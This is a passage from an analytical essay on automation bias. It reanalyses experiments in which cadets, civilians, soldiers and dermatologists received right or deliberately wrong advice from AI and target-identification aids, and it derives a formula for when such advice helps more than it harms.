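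The same counts can be used to estimate roughly how often the advice helped. If exactly half of it was right, civilians switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one about 80 times, compared with the 143 times they gave up a right answer, so they would have done better to ignore the AI. Cadets made about 29 corrections and 20 new errors. The estimate of 29 is very uncertain, because random variation in how many trials had right advice could easily change it by ten or more in either direction.

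If the estimate is about right, it is stronger evidence that cadets used the advice well than the paper's own measure of aversion is. Cadets who were right 77% of the time would have made about 59 mistakes that the AI could correct. They would have accepted about half of those corrections while giving up only a tenth of their right answers. But people who are good at a task can often tell which of their answers are doubtful, so this pattern could come from skill in identifying aircraft, without any special understanding of AI.

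### Why education may not explain the difference

The two groups differed in much more than their military education. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%, when guessing would give 50%. The spread of the civilians' scores also suggests guessing. Their standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average) was 25 percentage points, and guessing on five aircraft would give 22. Many civilians seem not to have understood the comparison or not to have made an effort, although they had clear pictures and unlimited time.

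Someone who is guessing has little to lose by switching to an AI's answer, especially if the AI has supposedly been tested extensively, while a cadet who is right three times in four has good reason to be more selective about switching. Both may be acting reasonably on what they know, but the person who guesses will still give up more right answers when the advice is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for practice scores, along with AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. After adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the civilians' (confidence interval about 19% to 81% lower). Practice scores had no detectable effect.

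That is weak evidence that skill was unimportant, because five rounds measure a person's skill very roughly. A single lucky guess adds 20 percentage points to a score. Luck alone would produce about four fifths of the variation in the civilians' scores, so adjusting for those scores removes only a small part of any real difference in skill. Much of the remaining difference could still appear in the results as an effect of attending West Point.

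AI background also had no detectable effect after the adjustment, which counts against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets. The cadets scored about twice as high as the civilians on two quiz questions about AI, and 14% got both right, compared with only 25 of about 9,000 people in the whole nine-country survey. But if this knowledge reduced automation bias, people who had more of it should have followed wrong advice less often, and within these samples they did not. The analysis assumed a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed an effect that first rises and then falls.

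The three years between the tests also matter, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and by May 2025 many students had seen chatbots make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues accept that greater exposure to AI tools explains part of the cadets' higher scores on AI background. They still consider the comparison fair, because the aircraft task does not depend on technology and the average civilian probably knew little more about AI in 2025 than in 2022. The first reason is sound for identifying aircraft, but the researchers were measuring how people respond to AI, which could well have changed.

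The groups' opinions about AI fit either explanation. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more worried than civilians that AI is dangerous, but they were more excited about it and much less likely to call it sinister. They may have learned this mixture of enthusiasm and caution from their courses or from three more years of news and everyday use.

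The cadets may also have tried harder. Their course director had asked them to take part, and the task concerned their future profession. The civilians were members of the public answering a survey, and some appear to have answered carelessly. On the easier trials, they switched to the AI's answer in about 14% of cases, counting right and wrong advice together, but they changed their answer in about 24% of all trials with AI advice. Unless they switched far more often on the harder trials, many must have abandoned an answer that the AI had just confirmed, which someone paying attention would have little reason to do.

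*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows that motivation can change how people respond to wrong advice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions with access to AI advice that was always wrong. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought and followed the advice less and were more accurate, though they were still much less willing to admit ignorance than people without AI. The cadets earned their bonus mark for finishing, not for being right, but as future officers they may have cared about telling friend from enemy without a reward for accuracy.

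The groups also differed in nationality, since the civilians came from nine countries and the cadets attended a single American academy. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful or better at comparing shapes before their training began. A fairer test would compare cadets with students at a similarly selective American university in the same month, or test the same cadets before and after a course on AI. Training may well help, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend it among other remedies in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, but the West Point results cannot show how much it contributed.

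### Task skill and AI knowledge in nine countries

The larger survey is better for separating the effects of task skill and AI knowledge, because its participants varied widely in both. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than they would have by guessing.

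The researchers measured participants' background in AI with an index of knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (such as following news about AI) and experience (programming and using AI applications). They expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, those who know a little would trust it too much, and those who know a lot would recognise its limits.

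The results roughly followed that pattern. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The rise was steepest for familiarity alone, from 19% to 29%, before a fall to 22%.

The fall in switching at the upper end of the scale is less certain than these figures suggest. The scale runs to 1, but nobody in the survey scored above about 0.9. At that score, Horowitz and Kahn's published equation gives a switching rate of about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no AI background. The equation also assumes a simple curve with one bend, and few people scored high enough to test the curve's right-hand side.

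The curve doesn't show how good people's judgment was, either, because it counts switches to right and wrong answers together. A lower rate could mean wiser use of the advice or just less use of it. Another analysis, of people with low practice scores, separated the two kinds of switch. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches that changed their accuracy were corrections and half were new errors. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% were corrections. This is the best sign in the survey that knowing about AI helps people choose when to follow it, although people with the most AI background may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they looked at the pictures.

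Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were further along this curve, towards appropriate reliance on AI. The cadets' AI background averaged 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the young civilians. In the simple averages from the nine-country survey, switching peaked at a score of about 0.2, which would put the cadets well past the peak. But in the fitted equation, which also accounts for age, education and other differences, the peak is at about 0.42. With the weights Horowitz and Kahn used for the original index, the cadets' average would be about 0.39. That would put them almost exactly at the peak, so the curve cannot explain why they switched so little.

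Skill had a simpler relationship with switching. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. The true effect of skill is probably larger, because luck also accounts for most of the variation in these practice scores. People with perfect scores were also more influenced by the description of the AI, switching about 20% of the time when told it was well tested and 16% when not, while people with low scores switched about equally often with either description.

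Like the skilled civilians in the survey, the cadets had good practice scores, seldom switched their answers, and paid attention to how much testing the AI was said to have had. The civilians did so without a West Point education. That education may still have contributed, perhaps partly by giving cadets the skill itself. But an army that wants soldiers to resist wrong identifications should not assume that a course about AI can replace practice in recognising aircraft.

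Horowitz and Kahn call the practice score a measure of self-confidence because participants knew how they had done. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of skill from the effect of knowing one is skilled. Skilled people who are unsure of their ability may respond quite differently.

### Simulated drone strikes with a robot adviser

The participants in two drone warfare simulations were skilled but uncertain in this way. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

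Each of the 12 trials ran as follows:

1. Eight aerial photographs flashed past, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol that marked the place as containing enemies or civilian allies.
2. One photograph reappeared without its symbol. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. A robot gave its own identification. It agreed with the participant in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right.
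4. The participant identified the target again and gave a new confidence rating.
5. The robot repeated its agreement or objection, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and online participants in 67.3%. When it agreed, they did so in only 1.2% and 2.2% of cases respectively, so they were responding to the robot and not answering at random. When deciding whether to fire, students went against their first identification in 61.9% of cases after the robot disagreed, and online participants in 66.7%.

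The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. If a machine disagrees with them at random, it is wrong in about 72% of the disagreements, so switching to its answer is usually a mistake. In trials with disagreement, the students' accuracy fell to 53.8%. If their first answers were equally accurate in those trials, they must have abandoned about 53% of their right answers and corrected about 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were right, but far too little to prevent a large drop in accuracy. Online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

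UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% for final choices in general. This overstates the drop for the students because it leaves out the half of the trials in which the robot agreed with them. Their final accuracy over all the trials must have been about 63%.

The robot's agreement carried no information, but it also raised participants' confidence by about 16 points, an effect that accuracy figures don't measure. A drone operator who is wrong may therefore fire more confidently if a machine agrees.

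The robot's appearance mattered little, although Holbrook and colleagues had expected a humanlike robot to be more persuasive. A life-sized robot in the room influenced students no more than its image on a screen. Online, participants reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that displayed its answers as plain text. What people thought of the robot's ability mattered more. Participants who considered it intelligent changed their answers more often, and on average the online group rated it as better at the task than themselves, even though it had warned them that it could make mistakes.

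Participants were more willing to change their minds after identifying enemies than after identifying civilian allies. Holbrook and colleagues see this as evidence that participants took the simulation seriously and were reluctant to kill. If the difference holds in real operations, wrong machine advice to attack may mislead people somewhat less often than wrong advice to hold back.

The students were nearly as accurate as the West Point cadets had been in the practice rounds, yet they gave up about half of their right answers, while the cadets gave up about a tenth. Military training may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features and knew from the practice rounds how well they could use it. The students relied on their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second, never learned whether they had been right, and rated their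 confidence at only 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been much more confident in it (66) than those who changed it (49).

Expertise may offer little protection when nobody can check the answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the analysis of cause and effect in data, an AI agent to help evaluate a policy. The practitioners faced several choices between two defensible methods, and a coin toss decided which method the agent favoured each time. They followed its preference 86% of the time. This shows skilled people letting a machine settle questions in their own field, though it was not automation bias in the sense of accepting a wrong answer, because both methods were defensible.

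Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military target identification, and recommend testing people with relevant expertise in more realistic conditions. Such people may respond differently. The Australian Army Research Centre describes realistic simulations of lethal decisions which suggest that people sometimes place no trust in an AI's information. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike threatened many civilians (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026).

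## Soldiers using imperfect target identification aids

Military laboratories in the United States and Canada have tested people with target identification aids since the early 2000s, and some of the participants were serving soldiers. The aids were simpler than current AI, and the researchers usually simulated them and chose in advance which mistakes they would make. The results are therefore evidence about how people respond to a machine that is sometimes wrong, but not about how often today's image recognition is wrong.

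### Devices that query a target and devices that label it

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, describes the devices that the US Army developed in response. The version for foot soldiers was meant to work like this:

1. The soldier aims at a person, and a laser on the rifle sends a coded query.
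2. If the person has a working transponder on the helmet, it sends back a coded reply.
3. The soldier's device reports "friend" after a valid reply and "unknown" otherwise.

A valid reply is strong evidence that a target is friendly, because enemies do not normally carry the transponders. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian military research project, explains that a target that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. Batteries run out, equipment breaks, and allied troops may not have the right device.

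How strongly silence suggests an enemy also depends on the mix of enemies and friends in the area. Suppose 60% of friends reply and no enemies do. Among ten enemies and five friends, 12 targets stay silent, and only two of them are friends. Among ten enemies and 90 friends, 46 stay silent, and 36 of them are friends. In the second case, a soldier who treated every silent target as an enemy would shoot mostly at friends.

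Image recognition software examines the picture from a camera and draws a box around possible targets or labels them. Because it needs no cooperation from the target, it can mark enemies and civilians as well as friends. But it can also label a friend or a civilian as hostile, a mistake that a query device does not make.

### Live firing with an aid that missed two friends in five

Kogler tested a simulated query device with 12 American military police soldiers on an outdoor range. They fired live ammunition at human-shaped targets that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. Each run had ten enemy targets and five friendly ones, which differed only in camouflage pattern. To imitate poor light, the soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. They were ordered to shoot every enemy on sight and avoid shooting friends.

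The soldiers pressed a switch to query a target and heard "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. With each pair of goggles, they completed one run without the aid, one with a perfect aid and one with a 60% reliable aid. Kogler told them before each run which they had. The 60% aid gave "friend" for three of the five friends and "unknown" for the other two and all ten enemies.

| Light through the goggles | Friends fired at, no aid | Friends fired at, 60% aid | Share of missed friends fired at, 60% aid | Friends fired at, perfect aid |
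|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 24 (38%) | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 17 of 24 (71%) | 0 of 60 |

The fourth column covers only the friends that the aid reported as "unknown". It assumes that nobody fired after hearing "friend". This is very likely, because no soldier fired at more than two friends in any run with this aid.

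Even the imperfect aid more than halved the number of friends fired at, from 83 of 180 to 38. But Kogler warns that an unreliable system may increase friendly fire if soldiers misuse it. The evidence is that soldiers in the darkest goggles relied mostly on the aid and fired at many of the friends it missed.

The runs without an aid give this warning little support. Wearing the darkest goggles, soldiers fired at 71% of the friends the aid had missed and at 68% of friends when they had no aid. They could hardly see the camouflage, and hearing "unknown" seems to have made little difference.

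Across all three light levels, the soldiers fired at 53% of the friends the aid failed to identify, compared with 46% of friends in the runs without an aid. If that difference is real, the aid's mistakes led soldiers to fire at about five friends they would otherwise have spared, while its correct replies saved about 50. With only 12 soldiers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The aid also did not appear to slow soldiers down or make them miss more enemies. Soldiers failed to engage about one enemy in ten with or without it. Their first shot came after an average of 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it, even though the query took 1.9 seconds.

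This good result depends on how the aid failed. It gave no identification for some friends but never identified an enemy as a friend or a friend as an enemy. The experiment therefore can't show how soldiers would respond to a confident false identification like those in the West Point aircraft test.

Knowing the aid's reliability had little effect on how much the soldiers said they used it. After each run, they estimated how much they had relied on their own eyes. The average was 42% with the aid that was 60% reliable and 31% with the perfect one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Light had a much larger effect. The average fell from 54% with the clearest goggles to 18% with the darkest.

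The description "60% reliable" was also confusing. The aid's "friend" replies were always correct, and 10 of the 12 targets it reported as "unknown" were enemies. A soldier who thought that four in ten replies were wrong would have trusted the aid too little.

### Unhelpful silence and false markers

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, studied civilians using aids that could make both kinds of mistake. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, and asked them to decide whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The students did this with or without an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

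The students over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it (rates of 0.27 and 0.13), whichever version they had. That is worrying for the least accurate version, which was right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, only slightly better than a coin toss.

Some of this over-use may not have been reliance on the aid, however. A student could make the same mistake as the machine without following it, as could the physicians whom Xu and colleagues called deferential.

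In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) separated the effects of missing and false markers. They asked 140 students and online workers to find tanks in computer-generated grassland while software placed tank icons over possible targets. For some participants, the software left real tanks unmarked. For others, it marked every tank but also put icons over houses. Everyone used six versions of the software, from 25% to 100% reliable, and knew that some were more accurate than others.

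False icons, even relatively few of them, made people worse at finding tanks than they were without help, but missing icons never did. With false icons, people overlooked more real tanks, although the software had marked them all correctly, and clicked on more houses. Both effects were strongest at long range, where it was hard to check what an icon was marking.

Participants spent less time on each scene as false icons became more common, as if they had given up. Those who saw tanks the software had failed to mark searched for longer and made up for its mistakes. Yet the two groups trusted the software about equally, so a survey of users' trust might not show that false markers were harming their performance.

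Soldiers in combat would have far more reason to keep searching than people doing an online task for three dollars. Monfort and colleagues accept this but argue that careful searching is tiring, so even motivated soldiers could not keep it up indefinitely. That is plausible, though they did not test it. Their results still suggest that Kogler's silent failures were a relatively mild test of an imperfect aid.

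### What changes when people know an aid's reliability

The soldiers in Kogler's experiment knew how reliable their aid was, but there was no comparison group without this information. Researchers in the Canadian project examined the information's effect directly. They had to work out how much people should rely on an aid before they could say whether people relied on it too much or too little.

The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell enemies from friends from their general readiness to shoot. The best readiness depends on how common enemies are and how serious each mistake is. It also depends on the aid's response. In Kogler's runs, the odds that a target was an enemy were 2 to 1 before a query. They rose to 5 to 1 after the 60% aid responded "unknown", and the same response from the perfect aid meant the target was certainly an enemy. The more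 reliable the aid, the less visual evidence a person who relies on it appropriately should need before firing at an "unknown" target. The researchers calculated the best readiness for each aid and compared people's behaviour with it.

According to Bryant, participants found it hard to estimate an aid's reliability from experience. Those who thought the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the direct link between their estimates and their reliance was weak. Participants relied on the aid appropriately when the researchers told them its true reliability. In a later experiment, showing the reliability and the identification in a single display instead of separately also helped.

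This result is better than making people more sceptical of every aid, because it means they rely less on a poor aid and more on a good one. But like the physicians who learned how often their AI was right, a soldier can't tell from the figure which answers are wrong.

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), another Canadian experiment, tested a hand-held map that showed the positions of friendly troops. Twenty-four people played an infantry soldier in a simulated environment and tried to shoot only enemies. The report's summary calls them "subjects", not soldiers. They used the map when it was up to date and when it was ten seconds late, both with and without a warning about the delay.

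The delay led participants to shoot more friends, whether or not they knew about it, but did not significantly change how many enemies they shot. A warning that the map is ten seconds old gives a soldier good reason to doubt it but does not show where a friend is now. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second will have moved 15 metres in that time, perhaps round a corner and into view where the map shows no friendly troops.

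The map may also have been more persuasive than a query device. In a first experiment, also with 24 people, Bryant and Smith compared an up-to-date map with a query device, a light on the rifle that came on for friends. The two aids were about equally effective at reducing shots at friends and increasing hits on enemies. But participants with the map leaned towards shooting, while those with the light or no aid leaned towards holding fire. People may understand that an unlit light proves little, yet treat an empty spot on a map as proof that no friend is there.

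Uncertainty can make people less willing to shoot. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (2009), by the same researchers, describes a simulation in which participants could use uniforms, equipment, behaviour and the reply of an identification device to tell friends from enemies. In some rounds, one of these clues became unreliable. Participants became much more reluctant to fire when friends had uncertain features, and slightly more willing to fire when enemies had them.

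Participants distinguished friends from enemies equally well throughout. The number of enemies they shot changed, but shots at friends did not change significantly, so an army that measured only friendly fire would have missed the effect of the uncertainty. Bryant's summary, published a few months earlier, had reported an effect on shots at friends too.

### A detector that finds one side more easily

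An image recognition system may detect enemies more easily than friends, or the reverse, perhaps because one side's equipment stands out more. When this happens, even an unlabelled box around a target is a clue to which side the target is on. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, tested this with 28 soldiers in a virtual battlefield. The soldiers looked for human targets by day and by night, with and without a detector. Depending on the condition, the detector was more likely to find hostile targets, more likely to find friendly ones, or equally likely to find both.

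The detector helped soldiers find targets, especially at night. Soldiers also told friends from enemies more accurately when the detector had marked the target, perhaps because they spent less time searching and more time looking at the target.

The detector's bias also affected their identifications. This can be sensible. Suppose the detector marks 40 of 50 enemies but only 20 of 50 friends. Two thirds of the marked targets are enemies, compared with a quarter of the unmarked ones. A soldier who leans towards "enemy" when a target is marked will be right more often overall, but the 20 marked friends will be in more danger and the ten unmarked enemies will be more likely to escape notice.

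The soldiers leaned in the direction of the bias, but not as far as they should have. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", where beta is the symbol for how much evidence a person needs before choosing an answer. This caution would have made the soldiers somewhat less accurate if the bias stayed constant, but it could protect them if the bias changed without their knowledge. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling users about a known bias, which makes most sense if soldiers do not fully discover it themselves.

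An earlier article by the technology site Motherboard describes an experiment in which the Canadian researchers did tell participants beforehand how reliable the detector was and which kind of target it was more likely to find. Participants stood in a room surrounded by screens and looked through the sight of a modified rifle, where yellow boxes marked some of the targets. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told the site that people who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it.

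Hollands also said that people detected targets much better with the aid, whatever its bias. Motherboard concludes that the aid helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it, but this merges two results. Having the aid improved detection, while knowing about its bias changed how people identified what they had found. That change helps if the stated bias is correct. If the detector behaves differently in a new place, informed soldiers may make more mistakes than uninformed ones, because they will apply the wrong correction with more confidence.

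Soldiers' expectations can affect their identifications even without an aid. Bryant describes a simulation in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a village and decided whether the people they met were hostile. When the instructions led them to expect a threat, they wrongly identified friends and neutral people as hostile slightly more often, though the evidence was marginal. A machine that labels an area hostile could have a similar effect before it identifies any particular target.

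The US Army tested a later kind of display, with less encouraging results. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 active-duty soldiers wearing virtual reality headsets guarded a checkpoint. They had to decide whether a camouflaged figure approaching through a crowd of civilians was a friend or an enemy. In two of the three rounds, the display highlighted the approaching figure but also wrongly highlighted about a third of the civilians. The researchers warned the soldiers that this would happen.

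The highlights made no clear difference to mistakes about friends and enemies. Across all rounds, soldiers misidentified 31% of friends and 15% of enemies, because they tended to answer "enemy" when the camouflage was ambiguous. The highlights did not show which side the figure was on, and the figure always appeared in one of four places, so the aid had little to improve.

The false highlights were also easy to ignore because they fell on civilians without camouflage, whom the soldiers did not have to classify. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that obvious errors do little harm, but it did not test whether soldiers can reject a plausible label that marks a friend as an enemy.

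### Little evidence on training or rank

Most of these researchers did not compare people with different amounts of training. Kogler did not analyse experience either, but the published tables list each soldier's years of experience and results. The four soldiers with three to six years' experience fired at an average of 3.0 of the six friends that the 60% aid missed, and the eight with one or two years fired at an average of 3.3. Individual soldiers differed much more. Without the aid, one fired at one of 15 friends and another fired at 14. With so few soldiers, all of them young, these results could easily fail to show an effect of experience.

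*Leading the Convoy* compared 29 American special operations members (average age 38) with 126 university students (average age 19). Participants had to choose a route for a military convoy. An automated tool recommended one route and a human adviser recommended another, but participants could also choose a route that neither recommended. A significantly larger share of the special operations members than of the students rejected both recommendations. A somewhat smaller share of them followed the automated tool, but chance could explain that difference.

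The special operations members also considered the situation less risky and found the task less demanding. This suggests that experienced personnel may approach a military decision differently from the students who often stand in for them in experiments. But it does not show that they handle wrong advice better, because the study compared which route people chose, not whether it was the best one. The groups also differed by almost 20 years in age, and choosing a route is slower and more deliberate than identifying a target.

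Researchers continued to test military participants in 2025 and 2026, including the West Point cadets and the Israeli personnel who tended to distrust a simulated targeting system. However, no one appears to have published an experiment in which serving soldiers with different amounts of training received deliberately false target identifications.

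## When AI advice helps more than it harms

The advice in these experiments varied widely in accuracy. The West Point cadets' adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss, while the improved AI that Groh and colleagues tested was right 84% of the time. A gain or loss measured with one AI therefore does not apply to an AI with a different accuracy. A short formula can estimate the difference by separating the accuracy of the advice from people's response to it.

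### Counting corrections and new errors

The formula uses five quantities, all between 0 and 1:

- q is the share of cases in which the advice is right;
- a is the person's unaided accuracy on the cases where the advice is right;
- b is the person's unaided accuracy on the cases where the advice is wrong;
- s is the chance that a person who is wrong adopts right advice;
- t is the chance that a person who is right adopts wrong advice.

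| Advice | First answer | Share of cases | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | qa | None |
| Right | Wrong | q(1 − a) | Corrects a share s of these |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − q)b | Spoils a share t of these |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − q)(1 − b) | None |

The change in accuracy is the corrections minus the new errors:

Change in accuracy = q(1 − a)s − (1 − q)bt

Advice has no net effect on accuracy when it corrects as many errors as it causes, which happens at q = bt ÷ [bt + (1 − a)s]. The formula assumes that advice changes an answer only by contradicting it. It leaves out people who reconsider after a disagreement and find the right answer themselves, which can happen when there are more than two options.

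Researchers already measure people's responses this way. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls s "relative positive AI reliance" and 1 − t "relative positive self-reliance," and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses almost the same names. Both measures are necessary because someone who follows all advice would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

### An invented novice and expert

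The figures in this example are invented. Without help, the novice is right half the time and the expert four times in five. These rates are the same whether the AI is right or wrong on the case. The expert is less likely than the novice to adopt the AI's advice even when it is right, but especially when it is wrong.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (a and b) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of adopting right advice (s) | 0.6 | 0.45 |
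| Chance of adopting wrong advice (t) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Corrections per 100 cases, if 80% of advice is right | 24 | 7.2 |
| New errors per 100 cases, if 80% of advice is right | 4 | 3.2 |
| Net gain | 20 points | 4 points |
| Break-even accuracy of the advice | 40% | 64% |

An AI that is right 55% of the time would raise the novice's accuracy by 7.5 points and lower the expert's by about two. The expert resists wrong advice twice as well but starts with more correct answers, so there are fewer errors for the advice to correct and more right answers to lose. Even if the expert responded to advice as the novice does, the net gain from an AI that is right 80% of the time would be only 3.2 points, so the expert's greater caution does not explain the small gain.

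The example also shows why experiments with falsified advice can make experts look as vulnerable as novices. If every piece of advice were wrong, the novice would lose 20 points and the expert 16. An experiment with only 14 experts, like the one in 2020, could not reliably detect that four-point difference, even though the expert in the example is half as likely as the novice to give up a right answer.

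Both people can benefit from an AI that is less accurate than they are, because they accept correct advice more readily than wrong advice. Someone who accepted both at the same rate would benefit only from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

In practice, a person's s and t can change with feedback or even the order of the buttons on a screen. People may also follow an AI less once they notice that it is often wrong, but they may not adjust enough. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, people may go on depending on an automated aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. The invented example suggests that no single cut-off suits everyone, since an AI that is right 55% of the time is worth following for one user but not for the other.

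Berger and colleagues use the same formula with a and b set equal, with values measured in ten datasets. The AI contradicted people correctly in 21% of cases and wrongly in 13%. People adopted the right advice 34% of the time and the wrong advice 20% of the time, so the formula gives about 7.1 corrections and 2.6 new errors per 100 cases, a net gain of 4.5 points. The accuracies in the same paper imply a gain of only about three points. One likely reason is that some of the studies tested different people with and without advice. For those studies, the researchers had to infer switches from group averages, and they counted any apparent move away from the advice as zero, which would make both adoption rates too high.

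### When people and machines fail on the same cases

In the data from Berger and colleagues, people seem to have done better when the AI was right than when it was wrong, whereas the invented example assumed they do equally well either way. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so people must have been right on about 73% of the cases it got right and 57% of those it got wrong.

The gap can be much larger on extreme cases. The six dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues were right on 66.2% of the images that all five networks had classified correctly and 29.6% of those that all five had misclassified. All five networks misclassified 823 images, when chance would have produced about three such images at most. Cino and colleagues point out that physicians may do badly on images an AI gets wrong because the images are hard, rather than because of the AI's advice.

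Suppose the invented expert is right on only 40% of the cases where the AI is wrong, instead of 80%. New errors fall from 3.2 to 1.6 per 100 cases. But to still be right 80% of the time overall, the expert must be right on 90% of the other cases, which leaves fewer mistakes for the AI to correct. Corrections fall from 7.2 to 3.6 per 100 cases, so the net gain drops from four percentage points to two.

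This is easier to see with the formula rearranged. If p is the person's overall unaided accuracy, then:

Change in accuracy = s(q − p) + (s − t)(1 − q)b

The first part, s(q − p), is the benefit of having an adviser more accurate than oneself. It accounts for 18 of the novice's 20 points but none of the expert's four, since the expert and the AI are equally accurate. The rest depends on the person telling right advice from wrong and being right in some cases where the AI is wrong. If the expert were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong, the expert would gain nothing.

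Overlap can also make people overestimate how much evidence they have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a person who treats the AI's information as new even when it repeats what the person already knew. When the overlap is below one half on the model's scale, even a weak AI helps. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and the more overlap there is, the better the AI has to be to avoid doing harm. Agreement is harmless in the simpler formula, so this danger doesn't appear there.

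### When one mistake is worse than another

Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and an unneeded biopsy as one mistake each. One way to weigh them differently is to ask how likely melanoma must be before a clinician would take a biopsy. A clinician with a 5% threshold accepts 19 unneeded biopsies for each melanoma found, so they treat a missed melanoma as 19 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that at a 10% threshold, a missed cancer is nine times as bad.

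With these weights, advice can raise accuracy and still do more harm than good. Suppose that, among 1,000 lesions, advice prevents 60 unneeded excisions but causes four missed melanomas. Accuracy rises by 5.6 points, but with a weight of 19, the four missed melanomas are as bad as 76 unneeded excisions, which is more than the 60 prevented. The formula should therefore be applied separately to cancers and harmless lesions. An AI that leans towards false alarms, such as the one in the English clinics, has a high q for cancers and a low q for harmless lesions.

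*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) compared the unnecessary biopsies that AI advice would prevent with the melanomas it would cause doctors to miss. Eleven dermatologists at a New York cancer centre had decided to biopsy 603 lesions, of which 95 turned out to be melanomas. Before the biopsy, they saw a score from ADAE, an AI that had won a competition in 2020, and said what they would now do. They would have skipped the biopsy for 171 of the 508 lesions that were not melanomas and for four of the melanomas.

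If a missed melanoma is weighted as 19 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, the four missed melanomas offset 76 of the 171 avoided biopsies. This leaves a net benefit equal to 95 avoided biopsies, or about 16 per 100 lesions. The benefit disappears if the weight is more than about 43. A high weight is easy to defend here because all four missed melanomas were invasive. Two of these patients would have had another test or closer monitoring, but the other two would have had only routine follow-up.

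Results also varied widely between dermatologists. One would have avoided 141 unneeded biopsies without missing a melanoma. Another would have avoided only 20 and missed all four melanomas, a clear net harm if each missed melanoma counts as much as 19 unneeded biopsies. ADAE had scored three of the four above the study's threshold for suspicion, so wrong advice does not fully explain why they were missed.

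The decisions were hypothetical, and all the patients had their biopsies. Because the dermatologists had already chosen to biopsy every lesion, the AI's advice could lead them to skip a biopsy but not to catch a melanoma they would otherwise have left alone. The study therefore could not measure one of the main possible benefits of advice.

### Combining judgements made independently

If people are poor at deciding when to follow advice, one solution is not to ask them to. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

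1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides.

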